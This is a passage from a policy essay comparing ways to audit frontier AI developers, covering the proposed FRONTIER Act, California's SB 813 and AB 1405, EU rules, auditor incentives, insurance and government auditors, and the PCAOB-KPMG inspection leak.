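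Still, some standard like this is hard to avoid, because a rule that allowed no catastrophic risk would probably prohibit every frontier model, including those that help doctors or find security flaws. An assessor that compares benefits and risks must at least state its assumptions, which others can then criticise. The word "ensure" could also justify a margin for error, so that a model passes only if its benefits clearly exceed even a pessimistic estimate of the risk. The Under Secretary could settle several of these questions when writing minimum requirements for assessments.

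### Emergencies

If an IVO concluded that a model's safeguards were inadequate and that a catastrophe was present or impending, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours. It would describe ordinary weaknesses in its regular report.

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of the model. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and the developer could ask for a hearing within the first ten days. A final order would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

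The Secretary wouldn't have to act on a referral. The bill requires reports to Congress about the orders the Secretary issues, but it doesn't require the Secretary to explain a decision not to issue one. State attorneys general could opt in to receive referrals too, but they couldn't issue emergency orders. The bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This protects developers from improvised bans, but it leaves the decision to one political appointee.

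### Licences and lawsuits

To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for how it will measure risk, prescribe corrections and keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate. The bill leaves the detailed rules on conflicts of interest to regulations, which would require IVOs to report their sources of funding. Developers would presumably pay their IVOs, since the bill requires them to "retain" one and doesn't forbid payment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether IVOs were independent and whether there were enough of them.

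The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if the IVO's plan was materially misleading, if the IVO lost its independence, or if its methods became obsolete. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke it if a model the IVO had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This exception would give an IVO good reason to put its doubts in writing.

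An IVO that held a licence at the time would be immune from claims for any loss caused by a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct. Victims would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed the rules could not be guilty of it.

If an AI agent caused a cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property but injured nobody, the owners couldn't recover anything from the IVO, even if it had deliberately ignored the flaw. The bill prohibits IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but its fines apply only to developers. The IVO could still lose its licence, and lying to federal officials is already a crime. The immunity doesn't extend to the unlicensed firms that do the yearly compliance audits.

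The protection is presumably this broad because no small organisation could pay for a catastrophe, and few would seek a licence if one honest mistake could ruin them. Those are reasons to cap damages or to protect IVOs from liability for honest mistakes, but not to deny property owners any claim against an IVO that acted in bad faith.

### What would happen to state laws

The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and set conditions for their own purchases. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, this restriction targets the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

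Illinois could argue that its obligations are not "new" because they already existed when Congress acted, although the sponsors clearly do not intend that reading. If the sponsors' reading is correct, the Illinois audits might never take place.

The timing could also leave a gap between the ban on state laws and the federal audits. The bill sets no later date for the ban, so it would presumably apply at once, while the federal compliance audits would begin a year later. The adequacy assessments could take much longer, because developers wouldn't have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client. If no applicant qualified, or an Under Secretary who disliked the system approved nobody, no developer would ever need an adequacy assessment, and states couldn't require their own.

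A single federal standard would reduce repeated audits of the same controls, which add little safety when a developer releases the same model everywhere and which take up the time of scarce qualified auditors. Congress could get these benefits without a gap in required audits by leaving state laws in force until federal audits start.

### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. CIO Dive describes them as a framework for independent evaluation and audits, which companies could already seek voluntarily. SB 813 doesn't require anyone who develops or uses AI to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

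SB 813 instead gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how auditors can gain and lose designation as IVOs. The agency has to consider technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies an IVO assesses. An IVO may accept payment from those companies at reasonable market rates, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result. The agency also has to set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know what is practical, but including them gives the industry a direct part in writing the standards its assessors will use.

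Accounts of SB 813 differ on who runs the scheme because legislators changed the bill several times. The digests collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the Attorney General would originally have designated the private bodies. A later version would have created a new AI standards and safety commission, and an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes that version. GovBuddy's summary does too, although the enacted text below it contains no commission.

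Legislators also weakened the reward for companies that take part. Under the early version, if someone sued over harm caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, the fact that an audit took place is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. This is better for victims, but it gives developers less reason to join the scheme, which is voluntary.

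AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without joining a public registry, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. This probably includes a voluntary audit of whether a frontier developer follows the framework that California requires it to publish.

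Auditors register by giving the state their contact details, certifications, standards and procedures. Registration doesn't test their competence, and the registry must include a statement that California doesn't endorse them. The law bars registered auditors from auditing their own work or having an interest, other than a reasonable fee, that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They can't assign an audit to anyone who worked for the client on the relevant subject in the past 12 months, and their staff can't seek or accept a job with the client during the audit.

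Earlier versions of AB 1405 also banned auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit. The final law doesn't, so an auditor could sign a favourable report, apply to the company the next day and start work there a week later. The auditor would break the law only by discussing the job before finishing the audit, which would be hard for outsiders to discover.

Licensed accountants count as meeting the law's rules on independence and reporting if they follow their own profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, the state accountancy board investigates. This avoids making accountants follow two overlapping sets of rules, but it relies on professional rules that, as accounting scandals have shown, don't always keep auditors independent.

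Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the audited company, but no one has to publish it or send it to the state. The report must describe the audit's limits, including missing evidence and matters the auditor didn't assess, but the public may never read about them. The law protects an auditor's employees who report misconduct, and an auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration.

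Connecticut is also trying out IVOs, through a pilot programme.

### The White House accord

The voluntary accord of September 29, 2026 has an earlier deadline than any of the American laws. The companies are supposed to hire an outside auditor or evaluator by December 31, 2026 and aim for a board committee review by January 31, 2027. They are also supposed to have internal controls and a team to check them.

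These dates leave little time for even the least demanding kind of audit. A company that hires an auditor on December 31 could give its board a plan or some early observations a month later, but probably not a well-supported conclusion. A company that already works with an outside evaluator could report more, though perhaps only about its models.

The accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor or what the auditor should judge. It doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the companies gets a report, and the government can't fine a company that does nothing. Its main practical value may be that it makes companies find auditors and negotiate contracts a year before the Illinois audits start.

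### Europe's code for AI models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include large-scale harm to public health or safety. Developers can follow a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements. The European Commission's AI Office supervises compliance, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

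Signatories agree to test their models and to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them too. The code allows two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the full process. It can also skip the evaluation if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't find one.

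The first exception saves effort on minor updates, but the developer has to judge how similar two models are before any outsider has looked at the new one. The second is realistic because few qualified evaluators exist, but a developer could also qualify for it by offering unattractive terms, such as low pay or strict control over publication, and then reporting that nobody suitable applied. The AI Office can question such a claim because signatories have to explain their evaluations to it.

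Even without the exceptions, the code would not require an audit of risk management, because the outsiders only have to evaluate models. Signatories must review whether their safety frameworks are adequate and whether they follow them, but they can do this themselves.

### Europe's audits of online platforms

The Digital Services Act is the existing law closest to what American legislators are proposing for AI. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. Article 37 requires each of them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor determines whether the company met its duties under the Act, including the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as threats to elections or children.

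The platform chooses the auditor, but the conflict rules are stricter than those in the American measures. The auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the 12 months before the audit and must promise not to for 12 months afterwards. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to data and premises. The Commission and a national regulator receive the full report, and the public gets a version without confidential information.

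For each duty, the auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one. If the overall result isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. The FRONTIER Act's procedure for very large developers similarly requires the company to respond but not to comply.

Article 37 formally requires a compliance audit, but auditors can't check some of the duties without judging whether a platform's measures are adequate. Measures against systemic risks, for example, must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective". An auditor can easily confirm that a platform has a button for reporting illegal content, but determining whether changes to a recommendation algorithm effectively protect teenagers is much harder because there is no agreed measure of success. The Commission's detailed rules for these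 audits require platforms to give auditors the benchmarks the platforms use to monitor their own compliance. An auditor who relied on these benchmarks would judge the company largely by its own standards, much as an AI auditor does when checking a developer against the developer's own safety framework.

The first reports, most of them by large accounting firms, appeared in late 2024. Some auditors gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. They were being cautious, since the Commission might soon contradict them, but this left readers without their opinion on the duties most in dispute. The same could happen in AI audits. After an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, an auditor might leave out the failed safeguards because officials were still investigating them.

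The Commission can investigate companies itself instead of relying on these audits. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million after such an investigation, partly over the design of X's paid verification badges and its advertising records. Researchers can use such cases to check the auditors, by comparing an audit's opinion on a duty with what the Commission later found. They could do the same in Illinois if its Attorney General investigates some developers independently and publishes the results.

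## Ways to choose, pay and discipline auditors

Auditors who care only about money will be lenient when they expect to lose more in fees by being strict than in penalties by being lenient. The expected loss in fees is the added chance of losing the client multiplied by future fees, and the expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. Every proposed reform changes at least one of these four terms, and some improve one while making another worse.

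### Rules for auditors that companies choose

The mildest reform lets developers keep hiring their own auditors but restricts conflicts of interest. Disclosing financial ties leaves the auditors' fees unchanged. It mainly raises the chance of detecting a biased report, because readers who know about a conflict can examine the report more sceptically. Brundage and colleagues also want standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor.

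Readers of an audit also need to know the terms of the auditor's contract. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes audits of two companies that sell AI hiring tools. Pymetrics helped frame the questions its auditors would ask. HireVue controlled the scope of its audit and made people sign a nondisclosure agreement before they could see the results. The clients' influence made both audits much less valuable, whether or not the auditors owned shares in the companies.

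Banning auditors from advisory work reduces the future fees they could lose. The evidence for a ban is fairly good. Raji and colleagues cite research in which accountants did worse audits for clients who seemed willing to buy other services later, and garages that could sell car owners more services passed more cars that failed emissions standards. Executive pay consultants also recommended higher salaries when they sold the same executives other services. In one study, however, the prospect of extra work did not affect the quality of the expert reports that accountants wrote for takeover targets. Defenders of advisory work usually say that it teaches auditors about the client, but an AI auditor with good access can learn the same things by auditing.

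Rotation, which makes an auditor leave after a fixed period, also limits future fees. In the earlier invented example, an auditor expects $10 million in future fees, and a critical report adds 30 percentage points to the chance of losing them. If the $10 million is $2 million a year for five years, and the auditor has to leave after two more years, it has only $4 million to lose. Honesty then costs the auditor $1.2 million on average, while leniency still costs $2 million.

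Mandatory rotation works only if the whole firm has to leave. American law makes accounting firms rotate the partner who leads an audit, which may stop the partner from getting too friendly with the client, but the firm still earns fees from that client. Raji and colleagues call the evidence on mandatory rotation mixed. One study found few benefits from changing partners, although companies corrected their published accounts more often in the two years after a change, which suggests that new partners notice old mistakes. Long relationships do seem to make auditors lenient. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient with factories they had visited before. But auditors also learn more about a client over time, and a new AI auditor might spend much of its first year working out where a developer keeps its records.

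Few firms are qualified to audit AI companies, so a firm that is rotated out might also return after a few years and would still have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Rotating individuals every two or three years and firms less often seems a sensible compromise until there are more auditors.

Cooling-off periods, which make auditors wait before working for a developer they have audited, delay any job offered as a reward for leniency, but they also shrink a small field. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes together have only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Paying auditors during the wait would help, as would letting them audit other developers.

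These rules also need an enforcer. The United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after Enron to inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect did better audits than those it could not inspect, who mostly audited foreign companies. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the finding supports the idea that auditors work more carefully when someone may check their work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Bad audits would then be more likely to be detected and would carry a larger penalty, but the developer would still choose which auditor to pay.

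### Assignment by a public body and payment from a common fund

If a public body picks the auditor and pays it from a levy on all developers, an audited company can no longer punish a critical report by hiring another auditor, so the left side of the leniency condition falls to nearly zero. Raji and colleagues favour this approach, citing the Gujarat experiment and research on car inspections. Car owners who could choose their inspectors went to lenient ones, and were much less likely to return to a testing station that had failed their car.

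The levy could be small. If developers with combined annual revenue of $100 billion paid 0.02% of it, the fund would have $20 million a year. That would pay for ten audits at $2 million each, enough for the second assurance level on Brundage and colleagues' cost estimates.

Paying auditors from a fund would achieve much less if developers still chose their auditors. Who runs the fund also matters. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier companies pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first tranche. This fund could be set up quickly and without a law. Evaluators would no longer depend on one company's money, but they might worry about offending the industry, which would decide whether to refill the fund.

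Randomly assigning private auditors to companies is unusual, at least in the United States. Raji and colleagues classify ten American schemes for third-party audits, from organic food to nursing homes. In all six that use private auditors, the audited company selects and pays them. In the other four, a regulator is in charge and public employees do the audits. So although random assignment has worked in an experiment, it has little record as a permanent system. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend no payment model and ask for more research.

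Public bodies can also be poor buyers. They may choose the cheapest bid, take months to award a contract, or send a specialist in biological weapons to examine a cybersecurity problem. If only three auditors are qualified and two have ties to the developer, only one is left and the authority can't assign auditors at random. The authority could reduce some of these problems by assigning auditors within each specialty and letting small organisations form joint teams. It would also need a legal power to make developers open their records, since a developer that hasn't signed a contract with the auditor hasn't agreed to give it access.

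### Competition among licensed verifiers

Others think competition could help if the government set the right terms. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark propose requiring developers to buy oversight from private regulators, which the government would license and hold responsible for meeting its safety goals. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.) These regulators could use different methods, such as automated monitoring or inspections, and the government wouldn't have to know in advance which works better.

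*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify that a developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models could not sue the developer in tort, the branch of law that covers negligence. The bodies would oversee whole companies, because models change too often to be regulated one by one. Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and that several bodies should compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. When he wrote the paper, he was a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that turned the idea into model legislation and now promotes it as "independent verification organizations".

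A commentary in Fortune (2026) defends the FRONTIER Act partly because it would create a market for verification, which could grow into a profession that attracts engineers. More verifiers would relieve the shortage. But a developer would also have more verifiers to switch to after a critical report, so writing one would carry a greater risk of losing the client. The main objection in AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* is that verifiers have a financial reason to keep standards low if developers select and pay them. The car inspectors are an example of how such competition can lower standards.

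Advocates of these markets rely on outcome targets and the threat of losing a licence. An outcome target specifies the result, such as a maximum chance of catastrophe, and leaves the methods to the verifier. A verifier that uses low standards to attract clients should then miss the target and lose its licence, and therefore all its clients. Suppose a verifier has five clients, each worth $10 million in future fees. Pleasing one of them saves it $3 million on average, as in the earlier example, while losing the licence would cost it $50 million. Honesty is then more profitable if the chance of detection is above 6%. For a verifier with one client and no other assets, the chance would have to be above 30%.

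It is hard to notice when a verifier has missed a target for rare events. If the target is a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe each year and a lenient verifier tolerates 1 in 100, a developer still has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. The authority would see a clean record and renew the verifier's licence. To detect the leniency, it would have to look at more frequent events, such as near misses, failed safeguards or errors found when another team repeats the verifier's tests. *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits* suggests judging auditors against rivals and government institutes, which would also reveal differences before a disaster. Even then, an authority might hesitate to revoke the licence of a verifier that served half the industry, because all its clients would need a new verifier at once.

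Ball's legal shield could make this worse, because lawsuits are one way people discover negligence. The government could reduce this problem by making the shield depend on the verifier's licence. If a verifier lost its licence, all its clients would lose their protection, so they would have a reason to avoid a verifier known for leniency. Without some such penalty for clients, a market in which developers choose their verifiers looks weaker than a system that assigns verifiers and pays them from a common fund.

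### Insurers in place of chosen auditors

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* recommends making developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that overlooks a danger may have to pay for the damage, so it has a financial stake in assessing the risk correctly. In the leniency condition, the penalty would follow from the harm if a court held the developer liable, and an official would no longer have to prove that the auditor had been careless.

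Insurance can also make companies less safe, however, because a company that won't bear the full cost of an accident has less reason to prevent one. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers inspect and pressure companies enough to outweigh it. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though he says that it did not fund the research.) He concludes that insurers do best with rare, very large accidents and worst with small, frequent ones. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for minor pollution sometimes seems to have made firms more careless, while cover for large oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have made them safer.

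His best example is nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and bases premiums partly on what the inspectors find. It is the only seller of some of the cover that plants must buy, which may help, because an insurer that covers a whole industry gets the full benefit of making it safer. A blog post from the Institute for Law and AI makes the same point about fire insurance, where a fireproof house also protects its neighbours, which matters to an insurer that covers the whole street.

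The amount of cover an insurer sells determines how carefully it will check a company. Suppose a disaster bigger than any policy would cover has a 1-in-100 chance of happening each year, and a thorough audit costing $3 million would halve that chance.

| Who bears the loss | Loss in a disaster | Average yearly saving from the audit | Worth $3 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer with a $100 million policy | $100 million | $0.5 million | No |
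| Insurer with a $2 billion policy | $2 billion | $10 million | Yes |
| Society as a whole | $1 trillion | $5 billion | Yes |

These invented numbers show why Trout opposes a broad requirement for about $100 million of cover. He would require only the few leading developers to buy insurance, for specific catastrophes and with limits of $2 billion or more. He would also forbid them to use captives, insurers that a business sets up to insure itself. With captives, the largest developers would meet the requirement with their own money and nobody new would examine their safeguards. Even the insurer with a $2 billion limit in the table would refuse to pay for a $15 million audit that did the same job, although society would gain billions from it.

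The larger problem is finding anyone to sell such policies. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few might cover up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of roughly 6–10% of the limit, compared with 0.05–0.5% for typical cyber insurance. He expects the market to fail for coverage much beyond $500 million. Insurers are already backing away from smaller AI risks. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents.

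The missing money could come from several sources. Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make the insurance industry provide cover jointly if developers didn't. Trout (2024) earlier proposed a compulsory government programme that would charge a fee for each large training run, with higher fees for riskier runs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a fund, receive regular payments from the developer, and can lose their money if a defined disaster happens. None of these would cover the worst disasters, which might leave nobody to pay or receive compensation.

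In a mutual, developers would again be supervising themselves to some extent. Trout replies that members would watch one another closely because each would have to help pay for the others' disasters, and that mutuals have the best record of reducing losses. That is plausible for carelessness by one member, but less convincing for a risk that all of them take, such as training more capable models before anyone knows how to test them.

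Insurers also have little data. They have managed fairly well with known dangers they couldn't measure precisely, such as nuclear accidents, but badly with those they hadn't thought of, such as the September 11 attacks or long pandemic closures. Trout points out that governments didn't foresee those either. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers' most basic problem is that they can't see which models their customers use or whether promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed good ways to verify their customers' security.

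So an AI insurer would need auditors too. Insurance is best seen as another way to hire them, in which the client loses money if the report is too favourable. An insurer competing for business may still set its prices too low and leave the losses to its successors, or help a developer avoid lawsuits without making its models safer. Trout recommends strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it wasn't negligent, because the developer then couldn't defend itself with paperwork showing that it followed normal practice.

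### Government auditors

Governments could also do the audits themselves. Officials don't collect fees from developers, so their main incentives to be lenient would be favours and future jobs.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared audits in nine fields, including aircraft safety, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. It found more government involvement where risks were uncertain, accidents could hurt outsiders, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. Concentrated industries also tended to have public auditors, since a few large companies don't need a big, flexible supply of inspectors. In nuclear cybersecurity, for instance, public bodies judge the evidence and collect much of it themselves.

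They then chose between public and private auditors for AI based on the industry, the demand for audits and the type of audit. They recommend that public bodies be directly involved in safety-critical model evaluations, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Private firms could audit governance and security and run black-box tests, under public supervision. The logic is that a model's weights and its most dangerous abilities are too sensitive to share with many contractors, and that plenty of firms already know how to check an organisation's procedures.

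As a rough first approximation, Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees for this, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. For comparison, Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, and that its American counterpart has far less.

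The nine cases show how governments have divided the work, but Stein and colleagues did not measure how well the audits worked. They assumed that good systems match their auditors to the conditions of the industry, and some of their measures are crude, such as counting news articles to gauge public concern. The recommendation about sensitive tests is still persuasive because it depends more on the danger of leaks than on the comparison.

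Public auditors have also missed serious problems. Raji and colleagues point out that the US standards institute, NIST, tested facial recognition software for years without measuring how accuracy differed between groups of people. After outside researchers exposed the problem, NIST found that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. The Food and Drug Administration has largely relied on companies' own limited data to assess medical devices that use AI. These failures had more to do with the agencies' capacity and the questions they chose to ask than with money. They are a good reason to let outsiders repeat and criticise government tests where secrecy allows.

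### Immunity and liability

A developer may sue an auditor over a critical report or an unwelcome test, and people harmed by a model may sue the auditor over a lenient report. Protecting auditors from developers' lawsuits makes honest reporting less risky, but protecting them from victims' lawsuits reduces the penalty for leniency, so there is no good reason to treat the two kinds of lawsuit alike.

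There are strong reasons to protect auditors from companies' legal threats. Raji and colleagues describe how Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to researchers studying its advertising, Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed its critics. An auditor with a contract is safer, but may still write a less critical report if the developer can threaten an expensive lawsuit. Protection should cover honest opinions and reasonable tests, but not selling secrets or breaking into unrelated systems.

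Protecting auditors from victims' lawsuits is harder to justify, but unlimited liability could leave nobody willing to do audits. Suppose a careful auditor has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of being held liable for $5 billion of damage. Its expected liability is $5 million a year, more than the fee for many audits. A $20 million legal cap would reduce that to $20,000.

A lenient auditor with a 5% chance of exposure would still expect to pay $1 million under the same cap. That is less than the $3 million an auditor lost by being honest in the original example, so capped liability would have to be combined with other penalties, such as losing a licence. Capped liability would still be much better than the near-total immunity in the FRONTIER Act.

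Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, which would legally protect auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice, designed to avoid gaps in liability. Relying on best practice is risky while practices are so immature. An auditor might run every standard test but ignore an alarming result that those tests don't cover. Auditors should therefore lose protection if they saw clear evidence of danger and left it out of their report. They should also be able to admit past mistakes without losing all protection, because fear of ruin gives them a reason to hide those mistakes.

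### Why bounties can backfire

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how rewarding strict auditors by paying them for each violation they catch could go wrong.

The players are auditors and AI companies, and a government sets the auditors' rewards. Each auditor first decides whether to invest in good tools. In the main example, auditors with good tools catch 60% of unsafe companies and the others catch none. Each company can see which kind of auditor it has, but the government can't. The company then decides whether to develop AI safely. Skipping safety lets it move faster and perhaps win the market, but can cause a disaster.

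Good tools cost an auditor 1 unit more than it can earn from them, so it won't buy them without help. The government can offer 1.2 units in two ways. It can pay a bounty for each unsafe company an auditor catches. Or it can pay every auditor in advance and take the money back from those that failed to catch an unsafe company, which Bova and colleagues call vigilant incentives. The table gives the auditor's average profit under each scheme.

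| What companies do | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, poor auditor | Vigilant, good auditor | Vigilant, poor auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behave safely only if the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always behave unsafely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always behave safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The top row explains the result. When an auditor buys good tools, the companies it audits start behaving safely, so it finds no violations and earns no bounties to cover the cost of the tools. Auditors then stop buying good tools, and companies become unsafe again. A larger bounty doesn't help, because the auditor still has no violations to find. Under vigilant incentives, the good auditor keeps its payment because nothing went wrong, while the poor auditor has to give it back.

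Vigilant incentives don't work perfectly even in the model. If all the companies were safe regardless of their auditor, a poor auditor would make the most money, as the bottom row shows. Auditors could then grow careless, and some companies would start taking risks again. The top row shows that the payment has to exceed the 1 unit that good tools cost. Much larger payments would produce more good auditors but would also slow down companies whose work wasn't very dangerous.

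The model leaves out some important features of AI auditing. It assigns auditors to companies, so a developer can't look for a poor one, and its auditors are lazy but never biased. Its main example has 50 companies, and the benefits were weaker with ten, which is closer to the number of frontier developers. Most importantly, the model requires the government to discover later which companies were unsafe. In practice, the government might never discover that a developer took a reckless risk if no harm resulted.

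Still, the basic lesson that auditors should be paid for accurate work, whether or not they find a violation, probably holds beyond the model. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat followed the same principle. An AI authority could hold back part of each fee until a second team had repeated a sample of the tests, and pay it in full if the first team had missed nothing important. This would give auditors a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on a disaster happening first.

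### Which design suits which audit

| Type of audit | Best | Second best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of dangerous abilities that need deep access to a model | Government testers, with some outside checks | Private evaluators whom a public body assigns | An evaluator that the developer picks and can veto |
| Compliance audits | Assigned auditors, a common fund and back-checks | An auditor that the developer picks, with a fixed term, no advisory work and an oversight board | An auditor that the developer picks, without supervision |
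| Adequacy assessments | Two assigned teams that work separately and explain any disagreement | An auditor working for an insurer with billions at stake | Verifiers that compete for developers' business |
| Routine security certificates | A certifier that the developer picks, under conflict rules and spot checks | An assigned certifier | A certifier that also designed the security |

Compliance audits suit the Gujarat design best because a second auditor can often check the same records and get the same answer. Developers can keep choosing their security certifiers because many firms do this work, the standards are fairly clear, and mistakes are easier to find. Assigning certifiers to developers would make the certifiers more independent, but probably not by enough to justify the delay and paperwork.

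The ranking for adequacy assessments is much less certain. No experiment has compared ways of hiring people to judge the risk of a rare catastrophe, and two teams can make the same mistake. Hiring two teams is still worth the expense because neither depends on the developer for its next contract, and because readers can see where they disagree instead of getting a single confident report. An insurer's auditor ranks second because insurers may ignore losses above the policy limit. It could rank higher if governments found a way to make insurers bear much larger losses.

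All of this assumes there are enough qualified auditors to assign, the law gives them access, and the public body is competent and reasonably independent of the industry. Until there are enough auditors, governments may have to accept the second-best option for compliance audits. If the public body served the developers, assignment would be worse than an open market, because the body could assign every developer a lenient auditor and exclude strict ones.

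## Ways to protect the government authority from capture

An authority that assigns auditors to AI companies needs somebody to check its work, in case it starts to serve the companies. But the companies could capture that supervisor too, and then whoever supervises the supervisor. Adding another level doesn't solve the problem, because the highest level still answers to nobody.

Having several bodies check one another is more workable. Legislators can question the authority's officials, judges can overturn its decisions, journalists and charities can criticise it, and its own employees can report misconduct. None of these people has to be incorruptible. A company that wants to hide a bad decision has to fool or win over all of them, which is harder than doing so with one.

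Having several checks helps much less if they fail for the same reason. In an invented example, three bodies each miss 40% of corrupt decisions. If their failures are unrelated, all three miss the same decision only about 6% of the time. But if all three rely on the developer's records, and those records are false and mislead all three in a fifth of cases, they miss the same decision about 21% of the time, even though each still misses 40% overall. A fourth body using the same records would reduce this only to about 20%, while one with its own sources would reduce it to less than 9%. Shared staff and shared funding cause the same problem. If the authority, its critics and its inspectors all hope to work for the same few developers, adding more critics or inspectors achieves little.

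### The board that inspects accountants

Brundage and colleagues would like to create an AI equivalent of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose record of more than twenty years is evidence of how such a supervisor performs. Congress created the board in 2002, after the Enron scandal. Until then, American accountants had largely supervised themselves. The board registers, inspects and disciplines the auditors of listed companies and sets their standards. At most two of its five members may be accountants by training, and an accountant can chair it only after at least five years away from practice.

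Inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. They choose some of a firm's audits, often the riskier ones, and read the files to see whether the evidence supports the auditor's opinion. The board publishes the serious faults it finds in individual audits. It publishes its criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm fails to fix the problems within a year, which gives the firm a good reason to fix them.

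There is fairly good evidence that inspecting audit firms improves their audits. DeFond and Lennox (2017) found that when inspectors reported more faults in a firm's audits of clients' internal controls, the firm went on to issue negative opinions about such controls more often, including to clients whose accounts turned out to be wrong. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) found that investors reacted more strongly to earnings surprises after inspections began, which suggests they trusted the figures more.

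Inspectors still reported serious faults in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024, although these figures overstate how common bad audits are because inspectors look for risky cases. The board has also been slow to punish the largest firms. The Project On Government Oversight counted 808 seriously flawed audits that inspectors had found at the four biggest American firms by 2019, but only 18 enforcement cases against those firms or their staff.

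### How KPMG got the inspection plans

In 2015 KPMG, one of those four firms, was doing badly in inspections and hired a PCAOB employee named Brian Sweet. He brought confidential documents, including a list of the KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect that year. Cynthia Holder, another PCAOB employee, later joined KPMG. Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the board and wanted a job at KPMG, then leaked parts of the inspection plans for 2016 and 2017.

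Senior KPMG partners used the 2016 list to have staff go over audit files before inspectors opened them. This defeats the purpose of sampling, because a firm that knows which audits inspectors will choose can improve only those.

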